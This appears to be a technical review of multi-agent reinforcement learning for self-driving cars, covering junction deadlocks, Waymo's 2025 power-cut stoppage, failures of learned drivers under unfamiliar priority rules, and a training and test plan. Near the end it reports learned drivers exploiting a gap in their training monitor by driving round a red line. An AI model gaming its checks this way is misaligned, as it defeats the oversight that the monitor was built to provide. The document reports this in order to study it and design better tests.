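Deadlock can be easy to miss in results for groups of learning cars. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained cars that share their positions and speeds to cross a four-way junction. They score a policy by adding 1 point for each car that gets out and deducting 1 for each collision, with a small deduction for discomfort. Policies trained with their own reward averaged 7.2 over a range of settings, so those cars were clearly moving. Policies trained with two older rewards averaged −2.3 and −2.8. A junction where every car stood still for the whole one-minute run would score zero, which is higher than either of those averages.

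Cheng and colleagues searched for deadlocks with a program that places up to about six copies of a driving system on the same stretch of road in CARLA. The program then adjusts the cars' routes and starting times so that they reach the same spot at the same time. The researchers tested Roach, the driver trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA, a system of separate modules whose cars communicate.

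The program counts one car as waiting for another if the first has stood still for five seconds and its intended path, just before it stopped, conflicted with the other's predicted path. It then searches for loops of waiting cars. Repeated two-hour searches on four kinds of road flagged an average total of 65.4 deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA. After watching the recordings, Cheng and colleagues confirmed only 46.4 for Roach and 48.2 for OpenCDA. They suggest from the flagged counts that Roach, the learned driver, cooperates better, but the confirmed counts are nearly equal. Almost half of Roach's confirmed deadlocks occurred at the T-junction.

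These counts show that both systems can deadlock with copies of themselves, but not how often they would in ordinary traffic, where nobody arranges for cars to arrive together. Random placement produced only 5.4 confirmed cases for Roach. Most cars that stop for a long time are stuck for some reason other than deadlock, so timing stops is a less reliable way to detect it than searching for loops. When the program only timed how long cars were stuck, people confirmed just 46% of its reports for Roach and 20% for OpenCDA, compared with 68% and 40% when it searched for loops.

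The standstills that Sisask and colleagues reported between an overtaking Tartu driver and an oncoming car are an example outside junctions.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked junctions. The company suspended its service until Sunday evening.

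Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Occasionally a car requests a confirmation check before it goes. With so many signals out, the requests came in faster than the company could answer them, and some cars waited for a reply in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. It announced an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively, which Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported.

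On this account, the original stoppage wasn't a deadlock, because each car was waiting for an answer from an overloaded help desk whose staff weren't waiting for the car to move. The chain of waiting ended at the help desk, as it would at a broken-down car. The stoppage was closer to overcaution, caused by a safeguard that had worked in smaller outages. None of these accounts describes how Waymo trained its driver, so the case isn't evidence for or against any reward.

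Deadlocks may have formed afterwards. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others, and that clearing them might have required moving particular cars first. He adds that this is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. But one car blocking another is a deadlock only if the blocked car is also blocking the first, directly or through other cars. We can't tell from photographs whether that happened without a record of what each car was waiting for.

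Robotaxis still stalled after the update. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked California for tighter rules on driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

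## Why a driver trained under one priority rule fails under another

Priority rules differ between junctions, and a driver that has learned to cross safely under one rule may break the law or get stuck under another. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a driver learns right of way only from the behaviour of other cars, with nothing in its observation to show who has priority, developers can use it only in "the same priority setup as that in which it was trained".

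Zhang and colleagues' example is *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, in which the surrounding cars respect road priorities and the learner has to work out from their behaviour when it can go. A learner trained on the priority road came to expect others to give way and drove more aggressively, so the priorities in training do shape the driver. Measuring transfer would mean testing a driver trained on one road on the other and counting its violations, but Zhang and colleagues cite no such count. They also trained and tested their own drivers at a single junction under priority to the right. Their claim is therefore an inference from the missing input, and how often a driver would fail remains unknown.

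### One crossroads under two rules

Suppose two drivers have learned to cross the same crossroads heading north. One trained on a side road with a yield sign, where the east–west street had priority. The other trained with the signs reversed, so its own road had priority. The city then takes down all the signs, which in Germany puts the junction under priority to the right. If both drivers keep their habits, each handles one of the two crossing cars correctly:

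| | Car from the right | Car from the left |
|---|---|---|
| German rule | Wait | Go first |
| Side-road driver | Waits | Waits needlessly |
| Main-road driver | Goes first, a violation | Goes first |

The main-road driver is more dangerous than the side-road driver, because the car from the right now has priority and may not brake. The side-road driver is more likely to get stuck, because the car from the left must give way to it and both wait in a deadlock.

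Zhang and colleagues' simplest reward, which covers only time and collisions, can be used to measure both mistakes. In the earlier example, crossing at once scored −3.95 points, waiting four seconds −5.95, and crashing two seconds into the crossing about −14.1. Suppose that going first carries a crash risk of 1% when the other car must give way and 50% when it has priority. (These risks are invented, and the results don't appear in the article.) The expected reward for going first is then about −4.05 in the first case and −9.0 in the second.

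The main-road driver learned a value of −4.05 for going, and it still uses that estimate when a car approaches from the right at the unsigned junction. The true value there is −9.0, so it should wait. The side-road driver learned a value of −9.0 for pulling out in front of a car from the left. At the unsigned junction it would lose only about 4 points by going, but it stands still and can lose almost 10 by the time-out. Both estimates were correct in training, and neither driver updates its estimate afterward.

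### Four causes

The driver Zhang and colleagues describe fails because its observation omits the priority rule. The junction can then look the same to the driver before and after the signs are removed, so where the two rules require different actions, it must be wrong under one of them. More training at the old junction doesn't help, because it only reinforces the old action.

However, other cars' speeds may reveal which rule applies. In Germany, drivers who have to wait must show this by approaching at moderate speed, so the car from the left will already be slowing down. A driver that had practised under both rules might learn to use this cue. The side-road driver had no reason to learn it, because cars on the main road hardly ever slowed down to let it in.

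A driver can also fail when its observation includes the rule, because it may have learned to rely on something else. If the main road in training was always the wider one, or always ran east–west, width or direction predicted priority as well as the signs did, so training would not favour using the signs. The mistake of relying on width appears only when the driver meets a narrow main road or a wide road without priority.

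A priority flag doesn't prevent this if it never changes. Suppose the side-road driver has a single flag that reads 1 whenever it must give way, and that it read 1 throughout training. A neural network multiplies the flag by a weight and adds a constant. Since the flag is always 1, adjusting either number has the same effect, and simple gradient training changes both equally. If the driver needs its preference for going to fall by 2 units, the weight and the constant each supply 1. When the flag drops to 0 at the new junction, only the weight's share disappears, so the driver keeps half of its reluctance to go. If the flag had always read 0, training would never have changed its weight, and switching it on would have an arbitrary effect. (This is a simplified illustration. A real network has many such weights.)

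Zhang and colleagues' own driver has a better chance than this of working under another priority rule. Its flags marked cars from the right but not from the left, so they varied within each episode. Its other inputs don't show which side a vehicle is coming from, so it couldn't use the side in place of the flags. It might therefore cope with a main road if its monitor set the flags correctly. Zhang and colleagues list other junctions and roundabouts as future work.

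Even a driver that reads the new rule correctly faces traffic that behaves differently. The side-road driver learned how large a gap it needs when main-road cars kept their speed. Under priority to the right, those cars slow down near the junction because they may have to stop for someone. A car that appears four seconds away may take seven to arrive, or may stop at the line. The driver has rarely seen cars from the left do this, so it can't reliably estimate when they will arrive.

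Finally, the reward and the rule monitor may still contain the old rule. This matters little after training, when the driver no longer receives a reward. But developers might notice the time-outs and train the driver further at the new junction, using Zhang and colleagues' reward for waiting and an outdated map. Because the map still gives priority to the car from the left, the driver would receive 0.1 points for every step of the deadlock, or almost 10 points over a full minute. The extra training would then reinforce the waiting that causes the time-outs.

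An outdated monitor can also hide the problem in tests. The main-road driver's old map gives no crossing vehicle priority over that driver, so the monitor would report an infraction rate of zero however often the driver cut in front of cars from the right, which now have priority. Updating the map would reveal those violations, but the monitor still wouldn't detect the side-road driver's failures, because it checks only the duty to wait. Those failures would show up as time-outs.

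### Why several rules can work equally well

Drivers that practise only with one another may not learn the legal rule. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as one of several possible equilibria, in each of which no driver gains by changing only its own behaviour. Two conventions are incompatible if it is no longer an equilibrium when one driver follows one convention and the rest follow the other.

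Priority to the right and priority to the left are a simple example. Two cars meet on neighbouring arms of a junction, with the same invented losses as in the discussion of deadlock. Each car loses 15 points if both go and 3 if both wait. If only one goes, it loses nothing and the waiting car loses 2. If each driver is on the right in half of its encounters and both follow the same rule, each waits half the time and loses 1 point on average.

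If one driver follows priority to the left while everyone else follows priority to the right, it loses 9 points on average. When it is on the right, both cars wait and it loses 3 points. When it is on the left, both cars go and it loses 15. The same holds with left and right exchanged, so both rules are equilibria, and a lone driver does much worse by departing from either. In this example, a driver does better to follow whichever rule more than half of the other drivers use.

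This also explains why training can end up with either rule. Early on, the drivers have no fixed habits, and slightly more of them may follow one rule by chance. Following that rule then becomes the better choice, so more drivers adopt it. By the end, the drivers avoid collisions whichever rule they settled on, so their training results don't show whether it is the legal one.

Lerer and Peysakhovich observed this with the side of the road that agents keep to. In their simulation, ten agents move around a grid towards goals, and each sees only its surroundings. An agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Across 20 training runs, the agents learned to keep left in some and right in others. An agent did well among those it had trained with, but scored lower among nine agents that kept to the other side.

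The collision penalty had to rise gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes, because otherwise the agents could get stuck in a policy of never moving. This gives some support to the gradual increase that Knox and colleagues proposed for overcautious drivers, although the game is much simpler than a road junction.

To teach a newcomer the local convention, Lerer and Peysakhovich recorded examples of what the existing agents did in particular situations. They then trained new agents by self-play with an extra term in the objective:

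reward objective + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action a in situation s, and λ sets how much the examples count. The sum rises as the policy makes the recorded actions more likely. Twenty examples, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to get new agents to drive on the right side of the road. Imitating the same 20 examples without self-play didn't produce a good driver. The examples are too few to teach driving, but they can determine which of two workable conventions the agents learn.

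The researchers also prove a result for a simpler form of learning, in which two players take turns choosing their best response to each other. The result applies to games where moving one player closer to a convention never moves the other's best response further from it. In these games, starting the players off with recorded actions never leads them away from a convention they would have reached without the recordings. The right recordings also lead them to that convention from starting points that would otherwise have ended in a different one.

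The method assumes that existing traffic is in equilibrium under the reward used for training. Priority to the right meets this assumption in the example above. A full stop at an empty junction doesn't meet it if the reward covers only time and collisions, because a driver saves time by rolling through. In that case, the recorded examples would favour stopping, the reward would favour rolling through, and the outcome would depend on λ.

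### Different orders from different training runs

In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) found that the order in which cars learn to let each other through can also vary between training runs. They call these different orders "driving cultures". They trained two to four cars at a simulated junction, with rewards for progress and penalties for delay, harsh acceleration, crashes and driving close to others. No reward or penalty concerned right of way.

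Each car had its own policy, whereas in most self-play all the cars share one. A car could therefore learn that it goes second at this junction without learning any rule about right and left. That knowledge would be useless at a junction where it met other cars or came from another direction, but Zanardi and colleagues didn't test this or mix cars from different runs.

They measured the effect of a poor order with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost to all cars in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. For two cars at the junction, the estimate was 1.28, meaning that the total cost of the worst order they found was 28% higher than that of the best solution. The estimate was 1.22 for three cars and 1.18 for four, and it reached 1.41 in a merging test. Each estimate comes from five to ten successful training runs, so worse equilibria may exist.

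Because the possible orders of going score so similarly, the cars have little reason to change the order once they have settled on one. A reward for quick, comfortable and safe driving can narrow the choice to orders that work, but it doesn't include Germany's rule that traffic from the right has priority.

The rule that emerges may depend more on what the cars can easily observe. Pal and colleagues' cars obeyed a signal at one junction and mostly went in order of arrival at another. Going in order of arrival would suit an unsigned junction in Sacramento, but in Stuttgart a driver that did this would go ahead of cars it has to yield to.

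### From Singapore to Boston

Two studies from 2026 moved trained drivers between countries and seem to contradict each other. Both concern which side of the road to drive on, not right of way, but they help show when a convention carries over.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on recordings from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and another on recordings from Singapore, where it keeps left. Each policy learned by imitating 3,200 recorded scenes, without reinforcement learning. The researchers then had each policy drive all the moving cars in 800 nine-second test scenes and counted how many cars reached their goals.

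In one Boston scene, a Singapore-trained car drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars collided and none arrived. In a Singapore scene, two Boston-trained cars drifted to their right and collided even though they shared a convention, presumably because they started on the legal side and met while crossing to the other.

The difference in driving side explains only a small part of the overall decline. Wang and colleagues checked this by mirroring the map of the new city, which turns left-hand traffic into right-hand traffic and changes nothing else.

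| Policy trained in | Own city | New city | New city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring recovered 1.7 of the 13.5 percentage points that the Boston policy lost, and 1.5 of the 18.8 that the Singapore policy lost. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to differences such as lane width, junction layout and traffic density. Crashes were a minority of the failures. With the Singapore policy in Boston, a third of all cars ran out of time and 11% were in a collision.

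Only one scene in Wang and colleagues' study comes close to addressing right of way. In it, a driver trained in Singapore enters a Boston junction without yielding and causes a crash. They describe this as incorrect yielding but don't name the priority rule that applied. The driver also failed to reach its goal in nearly half the test scenes in Singapore, so one failure to yield in Boston is weak evidence that a change of priority rule was the cause.

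*TerraZero* reports the opposite result for a policy trained by self-play on maps of American cities, which had never seen left-hand traffic. In Singapore, it scored 0.747 for realism, a measure of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human traffic. A policy trained on all the cities in the same data source, including Singapore, scored 0.748. No policy was trained on Singapore alone, so the comparison doesn't show how well a policy trained only there would have done. Each score comes from only about 100 scenes, too few to treat a difference of 0.001 as meaningful.

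A realism score combines many features of driving and could hide an error in one of them. The separate safety score is more convincing here because it takes the lowest of four results, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the correct direction and keeping a sufficient time to collision. A car that kept to the wrong side would have scored badly, but safety in Singapore averaged 0.833 across all five policies, among the highest of any city tested.

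### Why one driver changed sides and the other didn't

The two studies differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | Wang and colleagues, before adaptation | *TerraZero* |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Imitation of recorded drivers | Self-play without recordings |
| Training maps | One city | Several American cities |
| Input about the road | Nearby lanes and road edges | Nearby lanes and edges, with their direction |
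| Reward for following the lane's direction | None | Penalty for departing from it |
| Other cars in the test | Copies of the policy | Copies for realism, recordings for safety |
| Main measure | Share of cars reaching their goals | Realism and safety |

*TerraZero*'s road observations and reward (see the rows on each) most likely explain its result. Its policy receives the direction of each nearby lane relative to its own car, and loses points according to how far its heading differs from its lane's direction. It can therefore learn to follow the lane's direction, which is correct in both countries. A driver trained by imitation in Singapore can do equally well there by learning to keep to the left of the road, but this habit is wrong in Boston, where traffic drives on the right. The same problem arises when a driver learns to rely on the width of the main road instead of a sign.

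*TerraZero* instead credits the random variation in its training. Each car gets its own reward weights and its own limits on speed, steering and acceleration, all of which it can observe. This variation may well have helped, but the study didn't train one policy without the lane directions and another without the variation, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Self-play alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Wang and colleagues trained their Boston policy further by self-play in Boston, then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the policy trained only by imitation, but its success rate levelled off far below that of a policy trained on Singapore's map.

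For right of way, this suggests that a driver should transfer best if it learns an instruction that is valid under every priority rule, such as "wait for the vehicles marked as having priority". Li and Czarnecki's driver managed an unfamiliar ring road when given a flag marking those vehicles. However, neither *TerraZero* nor Wang and colleagues, nor Zhang, Lerer, Zanardi and their co-workers, trained a driver under one priority rule and tested it under another. The prediction that a driver will cope if it has the flag and fail if it doesn't rests on the mechanisms above and on results about which side of the road to drive on.

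### A remedy that works for driving side

Wang and colleagues' main contribution is NOMAD, a method for adapting a driver to a new city without recording anyone driving there. It needs the city's lane map, its speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. A program places cars on the lanes at random and gives each a goal further along its route. Copies of the driver's original policy then train in these scenes by self-play. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further term penalises the policy for moving too far from the original, to preserve its human-like driving style.

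After a billion steps of practice, which took 72 hours of GPU computing, the Boston policy's success rate in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the researchers chose. The share of cars that left the road fell from 36% to 0.9%, and the share that collided fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Imitating 3,200 local recordings had produced a success rate of only 55%.

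Starting from the old policy also seems to keep separate training runs compatible. Wang and colleagues repeated the adaptation five times and had cars from different runs drive together. These cars did as well as cars from the same run, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents, which were trained from scratch, split between driving on the left and on the right. Wang and colleagues' runs probably avoided such a split because they all started from human driving.

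The adapted drivers did less well when every other car followed a recording. Wang and colleagues suggest that the drivers had come to rely on other cars to respond when they merged or yielded. This is plausible, but recorded cars don't brake for anyone, so the test would be harder for any driver, even one that had learned the local rules perfectly.

The same remedy probably would not teach a new priority rule. A car can learn which side to drive on from the map, because the program starts it in a lane that runs in the legal direction and puts its goal further along that lane. A car that changes sides therefore tends to crash or miss its goal. The map gives no such guidance about priority at an unsigned junction, where the lanes look the same whether the first car to arrive goes first, as in Sacramento, or the car from the right does, as in Stuttgart.

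Suppose a team used this method to prepare a Sacramento driver for Stuttgart. All the cars in the simulator would start with the Californian habit of going in order of arrival. They would rarely collide, so the reward would not push them to change, and the penalty for departing from the old policy would discourage change. They could reach nearly all of their goals in training and still fail to yield to a German driver coming from the right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving customs are hard to capture from a map alone. In their tests, a stronger penalty for leaving the old policy also lowered success, because it kept the driver from adapting to the new roads.

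## Training and testing one driver for several priority rules

A driver meant for both Stuttgart and Sacramento must be trained under more than one priority rule. The procedure below combines steps that different teams tested separately, mostly for other purposes, with a few steps that follow from the failures already described.

### Keep the law outside the network

The first step is to put everything that changes with the law into the rule monitor. The monitor uses the signs, the arm each vehicle comes from and the order of arrival to determine which vehicles the driver has to wait for. It then sets the priority flags in the observation and the right-of-way term in the reward. The network only has to learn to wait for flagged vehicles, so a new rule changes its inputs but not the network itself.

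Suppose the car from the left reaches the crossroads first, the northbound car second and the car from the right last, all within a second or two. All three are going straight on. A flag of 1 means that the northbound car has to wait for that vehicle:

| Rule | Car from the right | Car from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound road has priority | 0 | 0 |
| Yield sign for the northbound car | 1 | 1 |
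| Priority to the right | 1 | 0 |
| First to arrive goes first | 0 | 1 |

These four rules produce every possible combination of two flags. Any fifth rule would produce one of the same combinations, so training on all four covers every pattern the driver could face here. Training only under priority to the right would cover just one. Li and Czarnecki's ring-road test is still the closest evidence that training on several rules works.

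The same monitor should supply both the flags and the reward. If a team updates the map for the flags but not for the reward, training will penalise the driver for following the flags.

### Change the signs and rules during training

During training, the flags should be the only thing that predicts priority. A team can extend Capasso and colleagues' random signs to whole rules by drawing a priority rule at random for each episode.

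Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did something similar with traffic lights when they trained the Gigaflow driver. They switched off every light in 20% of episodes. They also removed 20% of individual lights and 20% of the groups that control a whole junction, and set 5% of the rest to permanent green. The eight training maps came in 128 versions, some stretched, sheared or mirrored. The team says the changes to the lights prevented overfitting and helped the driver on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which the state of the lights is often wrong.

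The mirrored maps may help explain why the Gigaflow driver did well on nuPlan's mixture of left-hand and right-hand traffic. If the program mirrors the priority flags along with the map, priority to the right becomes priority to the left. Training on this extra rule could be useful because it keeps the network from equating "comes from the right" with "has priority". But if the team wants to keep the German rule, the monitor has to recalculate the flags after mirroring.

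Training should also include the four-car deadlock under priority to the right, where each car must yield to the one on its right. Capasso and colleagues left this case out. The monitor then needs a tie-break, because otherwise the reward penalises every way out of the deadlock. For example, it could clear one car's flags once all four cars have stood still for a few seconds.

Waiting times also matter, because discounting lowers the value of rewards that come after a long wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, so that running one was never worthwhile for a car with a substantial red-light penalty. Their driver still waited at the longer lights it met in tests. They also suspended the time penalty while a car stood still. Their discount factor of 0.999, with steps of 0.3 seconds, leaves a reward one minute away with about 82% of its value,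 compared with 0.25% for Zhang and colleagues' driver. A team could similarly train a driver on short streams of priority traffic, then test whether it also waits for long ones.

At least one rule should stay out of training altogether, so that the team has something to test transfer on.

### Add what the flags leave out

A priority flag doesn't show whether the driver must make a full stop. The driver needs a separate input for that, and another for whether it has already stopped. A reward machine can supply the second input.

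Flags are also of little use for predicting what the other cars will do. In the table, the car from the right has a flag of 1 both when the northbound car faces a yield sign and when priority to the right applies, but it is more likely to slow down under priority to the right.

The simplest remedy is to tell the driver which rule applies, using one input per rule that is set to 1 when that rule is in force. But the input for a new rule would never have changed in training, so it would be as unreliable as any other flag that stayed constant. A second flag for each vehicle, showing whether that vehicle has to wait for anyone else, would avoid this problem because it means the same thing under every rule. None of the studies here has tested this suggestion.

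Results with city labels suggest that labels alone may help only a little. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, trained a model to imitate recorded drivers from camera images in 11 cities. Adding only the city to the inputs reduced the average error in the predicted path from 1.16 to 1.14. A network designed to weight image features differently in each city, with two extra training terms, reduced the error to 1.05. In CARLA, with left-hand traffic in some towns, this model achieved a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner that ignored location. A city label combines lane widths, habits and laws, and it doesn't help in cities missing from the training data. Zhu and colleagues leave explicit local traffic rules to future work.

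Models that process language can receive the rule in words. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes from six countries. The models had to infer the country from details such as signs and number plates, and their accuracy on the same kind of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries. Giving them the relevant rule made up much of the difference, but giving them a rule that didn't match the scene sharply reduced accuracy, because they followed it without checking it against the picture. These models answered questions and did not drive, but a driver that has only ever received correct flags could also follow wrong ones, so the tests below include wrong flags.

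### Train with different partners

A driver also has to practise with cars that drive differently from it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* has the clearest evidence for this. Besides the comparison described earlier, it tested several drivers in 1,000 difficult scenes from real recordings, changing only the program that moved the surrounding cars. A drive scored zero if the driver caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. Otherwise, it scored up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping.

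| Surrounding traffic | Self-play driver | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by the same self-play | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| Aggressive | 46.5 | 20.8 |
| Car-following formula | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Normal | 42.6 | 14.0 |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 8.4 |
| Recorded human traffic | 37.1 | 20.7 |

The self-play driver scored 14 points lower in traffic controlled by the formula than in self-play traffic. Some of this loss is unrelated to training partners, because the rule-based planner, which had none, also lost 5 points. The self-play traffic was probably easier to drive in. But the self-play driver also caused about ten times as many collisions in the formula's traffic as in its own.

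The rule-based planner did worst in cautious traffic because it can't change lanes, and cars that yielded too readily blocked its way. A driver trained only with assertive partners may also get stuck when a car with priority stops and doesn't move. The benchmark doesn't yet include stop signs or traffic lights, so its scores don't measure infractions.

Training among recorded traffic is not enough on its own either, so a mixture of partners is safer than any one kind. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers directly among recordings of human traffic. These drivers caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of tests among recordings, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests among copies of themselves.

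Some of the other cars in training should break the priority rule. During Gigaflow's training, up to 5% of the cars occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The program left these cars' experience out of the training data, so that the policy learned to cope with bad driving without learning to drive badly. For right of way, a designer could give a few cars false priority flags, either all 0 so that they push in or all 1 so that they yield to everyone.

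The share of rule-breakers has to suit the crash penalty. Suppose 5% of the cars that should give way don't, the driver can't recognise them in time, and half of these encounters end in a crash. Going first then carries a 2.5% crash risk. In the earlier example with a six-second wait and a penalty of 1,500 points, the driver should wait whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%, so it would learn to yield to everyone, regardless of the flag. With a penalty of 15 points, it would hardly react to the rule-breakers.

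### Randomise the reward

Reward conditioning is a way to get many kinds of partner out of a single network. At the start of an episode, each car draws its own weights c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and its reward at each step is

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + …

where each r is one term, such as a collision or a red-light violation. The car also receives its weights as part of its observation. The policy therefore learns which action is best for a given scene and a given set of weights. Nobody else's weights are visible, so each car has to be ready for careful and reckless drivers alike.

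In Gigaflow, reaching a goal earns 1 point. The collision weight varies from 0 to 3, and each collision also deducts 0.1 points per metre per second of speed. The weight for crossing a stop line on red varies from 0 to 1. For its long safety test, the team set the collision, off-road and red-light weights to their maximum. Rowe and colleagues likewise fix the weights at one "careful-driver" setting after training.

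Neither reward penalizes failure to yield in itself, but a designer could add a penalty for it. As an illustration rather than a published result, suppose each car at Zhang and colleagues' junction is given a one-off penalty for breaking right of way, drawn uniformly between 0 and 5 points. In the earlier worked example, waiting for the car on the right loses the driver 2 points. Cars with a penalty below 2 would go first and the rest would wait, so about 40% would break the rule if they expected no crash. This would give the designer rule-breaking cars to train the driver with, without writing a separate program for them, and the penalty could be set to 5 in the finished driver.

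The weights may not have their intended effects, so they are worth checking. Sisask and colleagues recorded what their Tartu cars did in the last tenth of training. Cars with a low weight for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs contain such a car if the weights are independent. The other car's weight made little difference, so careful drivers could not fully protect themselves from careless ones. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, cars on the "cautious" setting collided no less often than cars on the normal one, and their ride was less comfortable because they kept braking to preserve a large gap.

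Reward conditioning is of limited use for a priority rule that was absent from training, because a weight sets how much a violation matters but does not specify which vehicle has priority. If the monitor applied only priority to the right during training, raising the weight makes the driver follow that rule more strictly, even on a main road where it is wrong. With flags, the weight sets how important it is to wait for flagged vehicles, and this can carry over to a new rule because the flags identify those vehicles. The randomised partners also help, since a driver trained with many driving styles is less likely to encounter unfamiliar behaviour in traffic that follows a new rule.

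Conditioning may also make the driver worse at its ordinary task. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), plain self-play scored 99.29% on reaching goals, while a Gigaflow-style version that received three random reward weights scored 94.70%. The study's own method, which gives each car a role and feeds it into the network differently, scored 99.41%, so the loss doesn't seem inevitable. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also objects on practical grounds that Gigaflow needed a huge amount of training and that someone still had to choose the ranges of the weights.

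### Add a little human driving

Human recordings can stand in for a missing rule reward, as in the self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues. They froze their model of human driving, called the anchor, and then trained the actual driver with one extra penalty:

λ × D(anchor ‖ policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It becomes large when the policy almost never chooses an action that is likely under the anchor. The constant λ sets how strongly training pulls the driver towards human habits.

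Using more than 30 minutes of recordings hardly reduced collisions further. The anchor also made the remaining collisions milder. Only 2.0% of them involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for drivers trained without human data. The driver with the anchor was also slower, needing 64 steps for an average scene instead of 38.

However, the overall success rate barely changed, from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it, because the share of drives that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored drivers still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases. *SPACeR* used a much larger anchor, trained on a full dataset of human driving, and improved a standard realism score from 0.710 to 0.741.

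When one driver is trained for several priority rules, it matters where the recordings come from. An anchor trained in California would pull the driver towards Californian habits in Stuttgart. Since half an hour of recordings is enough, a team could record in each country, and should include the priority flags in the anchor's observation so that it can learn how people respond to them. But 30 minutes yields only 200 nine-second scenes, and in most of them no vehicles will meet at an unsigned junction, so the recordings should concentrate on the junctions where the rules differ.

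### The test plan

The tests should keep everything the same except the one thing under examination.

The team tests the same junction under every rule, including the one held back from training, with identical starting positions and speeds. The most informative cases are those where the rules require different actions. Ma and colleagues selected their questions on this basis, keeping each scene fixed, substituting the other countries' rules, and discarding questions that did not depend on local law. This and some basic quality checks cut about 17,000 candidates to 5,800.

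When cars arrive simultaneously, as in Capasso and colleagues' work, it is easy to see who gives way, but not whether a driver simply lets the first car go. To test for this, the northbound car should arrive one, two and four seconds before the car from the right. The German rule still requires it to wait if going would hinder the other car, while the Californian rule allows it to go.

**Swapped and hidden signs.** The team reverses the flags without moving anything else. If the driver relies on them, the order of crossing should reverse too. Hiding the flags shows what the driver does when map data is missing, where the safest response is to yield. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. By the method explained below, the lines could still have mattered in up to about 7% of such meetings.

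The driver should also be tested with partners that break the priority rule. One partner should push in when it has to wait, and another should stop when it has priority. The driver should avoid a crash with the first, even if that means giving up its own priority. With the second, it should go after a reasonable pause, once the other car has clearly let it through. The team should repeat these tests with partners from a separate training run, with rule-based cars and with recorded traffic.

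A single score can't do justice to the results, so the team should record five outcomes separately:

| Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|
| Collision | Any contact, with a note of which car caused it |
| Infraction | Entering ahead of a vehicle with priority and hindering or endangering it |
| Needless yield | Waiting more than, say, two seconds when going is lawful and safe |
| Time-out | Not reaching the goal in time, with deadlocks listed separately |
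| Delay | Extra time compared with crossing an empty junction |

Infractions should be counted as a share of the encounters in which the driver had to yield, and needless yields as a share of those in which it could go. Otherwise, any driver will look good on a test with many empty junctions. Measuring delay also shows hesitation that the freezing rate misses.

These tests should use a different monitor from the one used in training, because a driver can learn to exploit gaps in its training monitor, as the Tartu drivers did when they drove round the end of the red line. If training used Zhang and colleagues' monitor, Maierhofer and colleagues' temporal-logic rules would be suitable for testing, with priorities worked out from a separately checked map. Someone has to watch the recording when the two monitors disagree. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this for Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA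 and attributed 16% of them to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights, and another 33% to gridlock caused by CARLA's own cars.

### How many encounters are enough

A driver that commits no infractions in a test may just have been lucky. If its true infraction rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

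(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Three hundred encounters without an infraction are therefore still consistent with an infraction rate of about 1%. The upper limit after n clean encounters is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. With one infraction in 300 encounters, the upper limit is about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 encounters in total, with no second infraction, to bring it back to 1%.

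These numbers apply to each rule separately. If the team splits 300 encounters evenly among four rules, each rule gets 75, and a driver with no failures under one rule could still have a true failure rate of nearly 4% under that rule. A driver that never fails under three rules but fails in 4% of encounters under the fourth would have an overall failure rate of 1%.

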